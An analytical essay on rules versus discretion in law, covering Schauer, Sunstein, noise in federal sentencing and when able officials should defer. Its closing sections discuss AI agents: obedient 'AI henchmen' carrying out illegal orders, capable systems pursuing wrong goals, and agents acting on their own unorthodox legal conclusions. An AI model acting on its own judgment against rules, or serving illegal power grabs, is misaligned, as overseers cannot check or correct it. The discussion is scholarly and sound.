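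Schauer finds the logic of this argument compelling, but he thinks it gives a false picture of how courts behave. If judges applied a rule only when it agreed with everything else that society values, results like *Locke* would count as mistakes, yet such results are common. In another case, the Supreme Court refused to penalize a two-lawyer partnership because a rule of procedure mentioned only "the person who signed" the court papers, although there is little reason to give a partnership different duties from a lawyer who practices alone.

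His explanation is the presumption, which yields only to "a reason of great strength". Most of the time the rule's result will be acceptable anyway, and occasionally a judge will set aside a terrible one. The presumption is visible in the cases between these extremes, where a judge thinks the rule's answer is somewhat wrong but lets it stand.

The critics' question remains: how can a judge know that there is no strong reason to depart from the rule without searching for one? Schauer tentatively suggests a "peek", meaning that she follows the rule unless she cannot help noticing such a reason. This fits the broken leg very well, because a cast on Glotz's leg is obvious at a glance. An exception that emerges only after a long search may be more like the special strengths of applicants in Dawes's admissions test, which looked unusual in one file but were common among the rest.

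Requiring strong reasons for departing from a rule can reduce errors. In the earlier example, officials had 1,000 cases, 100 of them misfires. They made 100 errors when they always followed the rule and 130 when they could depart from it freely. If 20 of the misfires are grave and 80 are slight, officials who may depart only for a very strong reason might correct 18 of the grave misfires and 7 of the slight ones, and depart by mistake in 10 other cases. That would leave 85 errors, including only two grave misfires.

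These figures are based on the assumption that reasons which seem strong to the officials usually are strong. A clinic could test that assumption by asking clinicians how sure they were of each override and counting how often the overrides they were surest of were right. A court system cannot test its judges this way, and Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence applies here too. Earl and Gray could both have accepted Schauer's presumption and still disagreed about *Riggs*, because a judge who accepts it must still decide how strong the reason is against letting a murderer inherit.

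### Sunstein's softer rules

In *Problems with Rules*, Sunstein (1995) recommends "legitimate rule revision", which would let more people, both public officials and private citizens, soften a rule's hard edges. For instance, a police officer might wave on a driver who is speeding to a hospital. This handles an unusual case on the spot, without a lawsuit. But this kind of departure is also the hardest to check, because an unwritten ticket usually leaves no record. If the officer waved on the drivers she liked and ticketed the others, people might never notice the pattern.

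Sunstein also favors rules that say who is entitled to what but leave the final outcome to private choice. Such rules can prevent some disputes about misfires. A late fee works similarly. Suppose the mining act had charged $100 for each day a filing was late, and had canceled a claim only once the filing was a year late. People with worthless claims would have let them lapse. The Lockes would have paid $100 and kept their mine, and no court would have had to decide what Congress meant by "prior to December 31". A fee would not have helped in *Riggs*, because paying one would not have satisfied anyone who objected to Elmer's inheritance.

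## Does the evidence on consistency carry over to law?

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, use teams of five friends shooting at a target to separate bias, where the shots miss in the same direction, from noise, where they scatter. Someone who sees only the back of the target, where no bull's-eye shows, can see how far apart a team's shots are but can't tell how well the team aimed. Noise in decisions is unwanted variation between those made on the same or equivalent cases.

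The ten judges who heard the two appeals over Elmer Palmer's inheritance divided five against five. Nobody can prove which side was right, but if the question had a right answer, half of the judges got it wrong. In general, if a share s of judges answer yes to a question that has a right answer and the rest answer no, the share who are mistaken is at least the smaller of s and 1 − s. Disagreement therefore sets a minimum number of errors even without a criterion for checking the answers, though it doesn't show who made them.

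### Bias and noise in one equation

When the decision is a number, such as months in prison, we can say exactly how much noise adds to error. Kahneman, in *The easiest way to understand noise is by thinking about measurements*, gives the equation, in which total error is the average of the squared misses:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose four judges sentence the same offender to 24, 36, 48 and 60 months, and the right sentence is 36. Their errors are −12, 0, 12 and 24 months, so the mean squared error is 216. Their average sentence is 42 months, so the bias is 6 months and its square is 36. Their sentences differ from that average by −18, −6, 6 and 18 months, and the mean of the squared differences, 180, is the squared noise. The squared bias and the squared noise add up to the mean squared error (36 + 180 = 216).

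Someone else may think the right sentence was 54 months:

| | If 36 months is right | If 54 months is right |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 36 | 144 |
| Squared noise | 180 | 180 |
| Mean squared error of the four judges | 216 | 324 |
| Mean squared error if all four impose 42 months | 36 | 144 |

The two critics disagree about the bias but not about the noise. If all four judges imposed the present average sentence, the error would fall by 180 on either critic's calculation. This is the strongest reason to think that the research on consistency applies to law, because the gain does not depend on knowing the right sentence.

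This result depends on squaring the errors, which gives large errors extra weight. Someone who thinks the right sentence is 36 months, and cares only about how many offenders get exactly that, would prefer the four inconsistent judges to a uniform sentence of 42 months, because one of the four gives 36 months.

Advisor Perspectives' *Understanding Our Dismal Ability to Forecast* (2021), a review of the book *Noise*, also lists several sources of noise as separate terms in the equation. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher overall than others. Pattern noise arises when one judge is hard on robbers and easy on fraudsters while a colleague is the reverse. Occasion noise is the difference between how a judge decides a case on one day and how she would decide the same case on another.

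### Psychologists and the formulas that imitated them

The best-known evidence that inconsistency harms accuracy comes from *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970). Goldberg reanalyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using personality test profiles. He fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's judgments, as in the Oregon admissions study.

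He then compared both with the patients' true diagnoses. By the count usually given, 26 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, again because the formulas were consistent.

A little algebra shows when such a copy will do better than the original. Let R be the correlation between a psychologist's judgments and his formula's, and m the correlation between the formula's judgments and the diagnoses. The psychologist sometimes departs from his formula, and c is the correlation between those departures and the diagnoses. His own correlation with the diagnoses is then

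R × m + √(1 − R²) × c

Suppose R is 0.8 and m is 0.35. If his departures from the formula are pure noise, c is zero and his correlation is 0.28, compared with 0.35 for the formula. To match the formula, he needs a c of about 0.12, so his departures must contain some information about the patients. Most of Goldberg's psychologists made departures that contained too little information to match their formulas.

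Researchers could fit a formula to a judge's past sentences in the same way and see how often she departs from her usual practice. But they needed the patients' actual diagnoses to show that the psychologists' departures did more harm than good. A judge who gives an unusually short sentence may be tired, or she may have noticed something the formula leaves out, and we can't tell which from the sentence alone.

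### Sixteen imaginary offenders

In the fall of 1979, interviewers visited 264 federal trial judges and asked each to sentence the same 16 imaginary offenders (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, *Sentence Decisionmaking*, 1981). Every case was a bank robbery or a fraud, and a card gave the judge seven facts, including the offender's age, his record and the money involved. The researchers set each fact at one of two extremes, so an offender had, for example, either no earlier arrests or twelve arrests and four convictions.

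The analysis used answers from 208 judges. Differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variance in prison terms. Level noise, which arises because some judges are harsher overall, accounted for another 21%. Pattern noise, which arises because judges react differently to particular facts, accounted for 23%, and the fact that contributed most was whether the crime was robbery or fraud. Together, the two kinds of noise accounted for about as much variance as the differences between cases. The survey could not measure occasion noise, because no judge sentenced the same offender twice.

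An earlier study found more striking differences. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Partridge and Eldridge had 50 judges in and around New York sentence offenders on the basis of identical reports. In one case the most severe judge chose twenty years and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient chose three years. But the judges answered by mail, without seeing a defendant or hearing a lawyer, and they made different assumptions about how much of a sentence the parole board would cancel. The 1979 interviewers avoided the parole problem by asking how long the offender should actually serve. Their cards still gave much less information than a real file, so some judges may have disagreed because they guessed differently about what was missing.

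### Real sentences before and after the guidelines

Studies of this kind helped persuade Congress to create the federal sentencing guidelines. The guidelines put each offender in one of 258 boxes, according to the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record. Each box has a sentencing range, the top of which is at most about 25% above the bottom. Judges could go outside the range if a case was atypical, or if the prosecutor asked them to reward a defendant for helping convict others.

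*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) tested the effect on real sentences. Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so over time the judges in one office should receive equally serious cases. If their average sentences differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the judges. The study used 77,201 cases from 26 offices between 1981 and 1993 and counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero.

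| | 1986–87, before the guidelines | 1988–93, under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Expected difference between two judges' average sentences | 17% (4.9 months) | 11% (3.9 months) |
| Average sentence | 29 months | 35 months |

Because cases were randomly assigned to judges, Anderson and colleagues did not have to decide which cases were alike. The Sentencing Commission had compared cases that were similar according to the guidelines' own list of relevant factors. It found less disparity, but Anderson and colleagues point out that this only confirmed that judges were following the guidelines.

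The guidelines may not have caused all of the fall. Congress set severe minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and judges did not use the guidelines in about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989. Before 1987, the parole board also set release dates with its own grid, which may already have evened out the time prisoners actually served.

Averages also hide pattern noise. If one judge gives robbers 60 months and fraudsters 20, and another does the opposite, their averages can match even though every defendant's sentence depends on which judge he gets. The survey suggests that pattern noise was as large as the kind Anderson and colleagues measured.

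An early version of *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) followed 42 judges and found that the judge's identity explained 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.08% in 1994–95. These shares are much smaller than the survey's 21%, partly because real caseloads range from trivial offenses to very serious ones, which makes any single influence a small part of the total variation. Even with shares this small, a person could serve five months more under one judge than under another.

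The Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *United States v. Booker* made the guidelines advisory. In *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*, Yang (2014) linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and found that disparities between judges had doubled since that ruling. Disparity fell when the rules tightened and rose when they loosened, which makes it more likely that the guidelines caused at least part of the earlier fall.

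Some of the noise may have moved from judges' decisions to those of prosecutors and undercover agents. When judges have less discretion, the prosecutor's choice of charge matters more, and so does an undercover agent's decision about how much of a drug to buy. Prosecutors' policies on rewarding cooperation also varied widely. In 1994, judges reduced sentences for cooperation in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in eastern Pennsylvania. A study that compares only judges in the same office will miss such differences.

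### Sunstein's case for rules and algorithms

Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm* that consistency is a major advantage of algorithms. By eliminating noise, he argues, they prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors. In their book, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue that rules work in a similar way, because they leave officials less to decide.

*The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) also discusses bail, using the New York City study by Kleinberg and colleagues. It argues that the algorithm did better than the judges because it was less biased and "not at all noisy". The strictest judges could have prevented just as much crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people, because they were also strict with lower-risk defendants.

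Sunstein warns that even an algorithm without noise can perpetuate discrimination if there was discrimination in its data or in the outcome it has to predict. In the bail study, though, researchers had records of what released defendants did, so they could check that the algorithm was more accurate as well as more consistent. For most legal rules, researchers can check only consistency.

Legal rules are also less consistent than algorithms, since people have to interpret them. The judges in the Palmer case disagreed even though they were all reading the same inheritance statutes.

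### When a uniform rule adds to error

In an interview in the Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman says that bias and noise are independent sources of error, so reducing either improves accuracy. This is true as long as the other stays the same, but a new rule rarely leaves the average decision unchanged, so it may change bias as well as noise.

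Suppose a commission orders the four judges to impose 60 months instead of 42. The noise disappears. If 54 months is right, the mean squared error falls from 324 to 36, but if 36 months is right, it rises from 216 to 576. Let b be the old bias and d the change in the average sentence. A rule that removes all the noise then improves accuracy only if

d² + 2bd < noise²

When d is zero, the condition holds for any value of b. Otherwise we need to know something about b, which requires knowing roughly what the right sentence is.

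We can apply the same reasoning to the guidelines as a rough illustration. If judges' averages follow a bell curve, the measured fall in disparity means that squared noise fell by about 7, from 19 to 12. The average sentence also rose by 6 months, which changes the squared bias by 36 + 12b, where b is the old average minus the correct sentence. Total error therefore fell only if the old average was more than about two and a half months too short. The calculation leaves out any reduction in pattern noise, and a growing share of drug cases may explain part of the rise. But it shows that a modest change in severity can easily cancel the benefit of greater agreement. Conservatives in Congress who thought judges were too lenient would say that accuracy improved, while critics who thought sentences were already too long would say that it got worse.

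Many legal questions have only two possible answers, so a rule that makes divided officials agree also changes their average answer. Suppose 100 officials face the same case, in which a statute seems to give a bad result, and 70 apply it while 30 depart from it. Forbidding departures removes 30 errors if applying the statute is right, but adds 30 if departing is right, because all 100 officials then get it wrong. The disagreement gives no reason to expect one result rather than the other. Defending deference on grounds of accuracy therefore requires some other reason to think the statute is usually right when officials disagree about it, and a study of noise cannot provide one.

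### Equal treatment without accuracy

The law keeps rules partly to treat people equally, and a rule can do that without being accurate. Robert Jackson, then attorney general, wrote in 1940 that it was repugnant to justice for a sentence to depend largely on "the personality of the particular judge" who happened to get the case. Judge Marvin Frankel, whose criticism in the 1970s did much to bring about the guidelines, gave the example of men who had refused the military draft. Some judges gave them the maximum sentence and others almost no time in prison. Frankel thought he could object to this difference without saying which judges were right.

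Frankel's objection is a good one. A defendant who gets five years because a clerk drew one judge's name from a box has grounds for complaint, even if five years is a defensible sentence. The objection also applies to departures from rules, as when one licensing officer makes an exception for a careful fifteen-year-old and another refuses to.

However, a rule can make sentences more equal by making some of them harsher. If two similar offenders would have received 24 and 48 months, a rule that gives both of them 48 treats them equally, but it keeps one in prison for two more years without benefiting the other. Some critics of the guidelines say that much of the fall in disparity came from the loss of lenient sentences.

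A rule can also be perfectly consistent and still treat people unequally. Federal law punished crack cocaine more heavily than the same amount of powder. Under Anderson and colleagues' definition, this difference is not a disparity, because it would remain whichever judge heard the case. Whether it is justified depends on whether the type of cocaine is relevant to punishment, which is one of the value choices involved in any measure of legal error.

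### Disagreement about what punishment is for

Some of the variation between judges may come from their different goals rather than from carelessness or mood, so it may not all be noise, which is by definition unwanted. The 1979 interviewers asked each judge what he or she mainly hoped to achieve in four of the cases. A majority named the same goal in only three of the 16 cases. Judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give longer prison terms, and those who wanted to rehabilitate him gave shorter ones. They named their goals after choosing the sentence, so some may have been justifying a decision made for other reasons.

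Among 116 judges who answered a longer questionnaire, attitudes and background explained about 40% of the differences in average prison terms. Liberal judges gave less prison time than conservative ones, and Southern judges gave more than others. Clancy and colleagues conclude that much of the disparity was "not at all random". In their view, guidelines replace each judge's own system of sentencing with a commission's.

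This explains the variation without making it fair. The judges may have had principled reasons, but the defendant was still assigned by chance to a judge who held one set of principles rather than another. A legislature could prevent this by deciding what sentences are for.

But the disagreement casts doubt on averaging as a remedy. Suppose half the judges would give a young robber ten years, to protect the public, and the other half would give him two, to return him to work while he is still employable. A uniform six years halves the mean squared error from either point of view, from 32 to 16. Yet both groups may think it the worst of the three sentences, too short to protect the public and too long to keep him employable. The equation assumes that a sentence gets steadily better as it approaches the right one, which is not true under every theory of punishment.

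Variation can also help people learn. Researchers could compare bail judges with an algorithm only because some judges were more lenient than others. If every judge had followed the same rule, nobody could have checked the rule that way. Courts in different states can similarly try different answers to a legal question, and lawmakers can compare the results.

This argument supports deliberate trials better than it supports leaving each official free to depart from rules. A state could test two levels of supervision on randomly chosen parolees, record the results and then adopt the better one. Ordinary variation between judges is less informative, because often nobody records it. It also harms the people who receive the harsher decisions, whether or not anyone learns from them.

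## Does a more accurate decision-maker have less reason to defer?

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, officials who could depart from a rule corrected 60 of its 100 misfires but mistakenly departed from it in 90 other cases, which raised the number of errors from 100 to 130. Suppose that better officials correct the same 60 misfires and make only 10 mistaken departures. Errors then fall to 50, made up of 40 uncorrected misfires and 10 mistaken departures. The first group would have matched the rule with 60 mistaken departures, only a third fewer than they made.

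If accuracy is the only reason to defer to a rule, officials who are more accurate than the rule have no reason to defer. In yes-or-no cases, an official who is right more often than the rule must be right in more than half of the cases where she disagrees with it, so always deferring would make her decisions less accurate.

A more accurate decision-maker may still have reason to defer to the rule in some kinds of case. Suppose that the officials had a personal stake in 12 of their 70 departures from the rule, and that 8 of those 12 were mistaken. If they followed the rule whenever they had a stake, total errors would fall again, from 50 to 46.

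### Reasons that survive greater skill

Even a correct departure from the rule can harm people who relied on it. As given earlier, k departures, r of them correct, change the result by 2r − k − ck, where c is the harm each departure does to other people's arrangements, measured in lost correct results. Greater skill changes r and k but may leave c unchanged.

| Officials | Departures | Right | Net gain if c = 0 | Net gain if c = 0.5 | Net gain if c = 1 |
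|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original officials | 150 | 60 | −30 | −105 | −180 |
| The better officials | 70 | 60 | 50 | 15 | −20 |
| Officials who never err | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

The better officials do less harm of this kind than the original ones because they depart less often. The harm is also small when everyone can foresee that the rule will misfire. For example, nobody in Bologna had made plans that depended on punishing the surgeon. But if a judge ignores the land register, a buyer who checked it before paying for a house loses just as much however able the judge is.

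When a rule works by coordinating people, as the order to keep left does, skill at judging the merits may be beside the point.

Limits on power do not depend on how skilled the person or institution holding it is, which is why Schauer would not let Congress revise the Constitution even for the better. Greater ability can strengthen the case for a limit. A police officer who is very good at electronic surveillance can catch more criminals, but she can also do more damage if she spies on her political opponents.

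### Counting the rule among the merits

A very able reasoner might reply that she can take all this into account by practicing Schauer's "rule-sensitive particularism". She would follow the rule unless the reasons against following it in a particular case outweighed the combined reasons behind the rule and for having a rule at all, such as other people's reliance on it and the value of leaving some decisions to others.

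Suppose a driver at a stop sign is late, which gives her a reason of strength 5 to go. She also has a safety reason of 2 to stop, since she might have overlooked something. On a busy street, the value of having drivers obey the sign adds 8 to her reason to stop, so she stops. On a desert road at night, with nobody to see her and no habit to weaken, she puts that value at zero and drives on. An official who gives rules presumptive force would keep the 8 in both places and stop both times. If a dying passenger raised the reason to go to 15, both the driver and the official would drive on.

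The legal philosopher Gerald Postema argued that a presumption in favor of rules is equivalent to rule-sensitive particularism. Schauer answers that they differ in who decides how much weight a rule gets, since only the particularist may give it none, as in the desert road example. He thinks this matters because officials who reconsider their own role will usually conclude that they should have more power.

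In principle, a perfect reasoner could use the method safely. She would keep left, pay her taxes by the deadline and respect the land register because she would foresee the consequences of not doing so. Real ability tends to be narrower. An official may judge the case in front of her very well but know little about how her decision will affect people she never meets. If her ruling makes buyers stop trusting the register, the harm will appear years later in other people's dealings.

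She also has to judge how likely she is to be wrong. Schauer accepts that a rule-sensitive particularist will count her own fallibility among the reasons she weighs, but points out that she may underestimate it. Someone who suspects this can reasonably decide in advance not to make such calculations at all. This is a good reason for caution in a judge who has never had feedback on her departures from the rule, but a much weaker one for someone with a long and well-kept record of getting them right.

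### Skill that nobody can verify

The official's confidence, even if it is justified, is of little help to the people who have to decide whether to give her the power to depart. Suppose that some officials would reduce the errors from 100 to 50, like the better group above, and that the rest would raise them to 130. If nobody can tell them apart and a share p are the better kind, letting all of them depart produces an average of

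50p + 130(1 − p)

errors. This is below 100 only if p is greater than 3/8. If one official in five is that good, the average is 114, and the legislature does better to bind everyone, including the officials who would have improved on the rule.

The bail researchers could not reliably identify the 10% of judges who outperformed the algorithm, though they might have with more cases. When a legal rule misfires, there is usually no later outcome to check, so a longer record would not help.

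People may also disagree about what skill is. Schauer says he is in one way glad that Justice Antonin Scalia, whose moral and political views he did not share, held a strict view of rules. He argues that anyone who wants judges to look beyond the rules has to consider whether they would recommend it to a judge like Scalia. Scalia was by most accounts a very able lawyer. Schauer's point is that a theory of how rules should constrain judges must count mistakes by somebody's standard, and a judge can be extremely good at reaching results that other people think are wrong.

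### Able people who disagree

Several able decision-makers may each be right and still make things worse together. Suppose five district tax offices all conclude, correctly, that January 31 is a slightly inconvenient deadline and that January 24 and February 7 would be equally good replacements. If each office picks one of the two dates at random, the chance that all five pick the same date is one in 16, so firms with workers in every district will probably have to keep track of two deadlines instead of one.

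An office that counted the value of a common date would keep January 31 if it expected the others to do so, but would have less reason to if it thought they were about to move. To choose well, each office therefore has to predict how the others will reason, as well as judge tax deadlines accurately. A rule that none of them may change removes the need for that prediction.

Schauer also observes that utilitarians debating whether to judge single acts or follow rules often imagine one person who both makes and applies the rules. In his view, rules have little use until different people do those two jobs. He suggests that feminist critics of rules, who want decision-makers to hear each person's story, might see some good in rules too. If cooperation matters more than individual control, rules may be useful because they make it harder for one decision-maker to cast aside what others have decided.

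### AI agents and the law

Legal scholars have recently taken up these questions for AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with some independence. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that in high-stakes settings, especially government, developers should have to build agents that refuse to break a broad set of laws, even if the people the agents work for order them to.

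O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal is for future agents that can do any computer-based task as well as a human expert, so it does not assume that the agents will be poor at legal reasoning. Much of their argument is about power. Today, a government that wants to do something illegal needs employees to carry it out, and some may refuse. Agents built only to obey, which O'Keefe and colleagues call "AI henchmen," would remove that obstacle, and the danger would grow with the agents' capability.

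O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that law is a better source of limits than the values of the companies that build the agents. They discuss Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 after Google had tried to make its images of people more varied. Critics saw this as a sign that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. The public has a part in making laws, and courts can settle disputes about what those laws mean, a procedure that ethics lacks. This is the settlement argument combined with a claim about who is entitled to choose the rules. It is strongest in a working democracy and much weaker for an agent operating under a dictator's laws.

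Accuracy matters less to the case for deference. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI system pursues the aims its developers intended, and a system can be very good at pursuing the wrong goal. So people may be justified in binding a very capable agent for the same reason the legislature bound all its officials, which is that they cannot tell from outside whether its departures from the rules would be good. Unlike the argument from power, this reason would weaken if researchers found a reliable way to check.

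In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe a wider field of research that includes designing systems to comply with law and borrowing lawyers' methods of interpretation. They too argue for compliance mainly on the grounds of settlement and limits on power. They observe that people who cannot agree on whether an action is right often have a formal way to determine whether it is lawful. They also worry that a group with very capable systems could use them to subvert democratic institutions. They treat legal compliance as a minimum, to which developers can add other safeguards.

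The case for borrowing methods of interpretation is partly a claim about accuracy, because its proponents hope these methods will help systems make sounder decisions in situations the rules did not foresee. Evidence for that claim would have to show that a system using the methods makes better decisions, not just more consistent ones, than a system without them.

### How strictly, and by whose reading

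An agent that must follow the law needs a way to determine what the law requires. It could rely on its own legal reasoning, but O'Keefe and colleagues fear that this might sometimes lead to "radically unorthodox legal conclusions," and that agents ready to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. This fear applies even if some of the conclusions are correct.

The agent could instead predict what a court would decide. Courts eventually rule on some of the questions, so researchers could score the agent's forecasts much as they score a parole formula. But the score would measure agreement with courts. A perfect forecaster in 1889 would have predicted that New York's highest court would stop Elmer Palmer from inheriting, and that many other American courts would let killers inherit. These correct predictions would not have shown that it could recognize when a rule misfires.

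Predicting courts is also difficult because some rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court. The agent must also ignore ways of winning that have nothing to do with the law, such as bribing a judge or hiding evidence. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the agent to a federal judge who has to guess how a state's highest court would rule, but may not base her guess on the fact that one of its members takes bribes.

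If millions of agents follow the same forecast, they will avoid the trouble that the five tax offices had. But one ruling by a single trial judge might then change how all of them act. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear disputes about the law governing such agents. This would make it harder for one judge's unusual views to spread, though a mistake that most judges share would still affect every agent.

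They also don't want perfect obedience. They expect agents should sometimes be able to act when the law is doubtful, and they note that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that other scholars pressed this point. People dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. If every agent complied with every data-protection rule, for example, rules that regulators seldom enforce could have effects that no legislator intended.

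Participants at the workshop also asked whether such an agent should follow a law's text or its purpose. A human attendant at the park gate makes this choice one vehicle at a time, but a developer would make it in advance for every case the agent handles. Neither approach is safe by itself, since an agent following either the text or the purpose of the park's ban would turn away the ambulance.

Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges and looks to legal theory for ways to guide the models. He draws on Dworkin, who held that judges should interpret the law by the principles that best justify it, and on Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy from earlier cases. Dworkin's approach gives a very able reasoner more room to act on her own view of what justifies a rule. Reasoning from cases ties her more closely to what others have decided, which makes her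 easier to predict but also more likely to repeat their mistakes. Caputo is concerned with how to keep powerful decision-makers within what the public wants when they face situations that no lawmaker foresaw. This concern is chiefly about power, and improving a model's moral reasoning would not remove it.

### The "Judge AI" experiment

AI systems have improved quickly at legal tasks. According to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while its later model o3 earned several A+ grades. But Kolt and colleagues point out that most tests measure whether a system can do legal work, and few measure whether it obeys the law during other tasks, such as by avoiding fraudulent claims when it writes an advertisement.

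One experiment tested how a model responds to precedent. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated the study by Spamann and Klöhn in which federal judges decided a war crimes appeal from an international tribunal. The study varied the precedent and the defendant, and the details that made one defendant more sympathetic were legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran gave all four combinations to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

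The model's decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on the defendant, the reverse of what Spamann and Klöhn had found for the judges. Law students in the same experiment had also followed the precedent. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, with little success.

The result suggests that a model can follow precedent more closely than experienced judges do, at least in one simulated case. Running one model many times shows only how that model handles that case, so it is not like consulting many judges, and newer models may behave differently. Still, irrelevant details about the defendant did not affect the model's decisions, which is encouraging for anyone who values rules because they settle questions.

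Ignoring the defendant's appeal to sympathy is not evidence that the model can recognize when a rule misfires. A crude program that always applied the closest precedent would ignore the appeal too. In the example of 1,000 cases, that program would make 100 errors, the same number as the rule, because it would never depart from the rule. Ignoring facts outside the rule is right when they are irrelevant, but exceptions often depend on such facts. For example, a system that ignored the Bologna surgeon's reason for drawing blood would convict him.

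To test how well a system recognizes misfires, researchers would need pairs of cases in which the rule plainly applies. In one case the rule's result would be acceptable, and in the other it would be so bad that people with very different views agreed an exception was needed. A skilled system would follow the rule in the first case and depart from it in the second. Researchers could build such pairs from cases like the surgeon's, but not from cases like *Riggs*, where able judges disagreed about whether a court should depart from the rule.

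Using human answers as the standard leaves open whether those answers are right. The workshop report describes a study in which people judged whether someone had been negligent in failing to take a precaution. They gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, although most legal scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more. Language models did the same. Their agreement with people does not show whether they have learned to judge negligence well or, as the scholars' view implies, have learned a common mistake.
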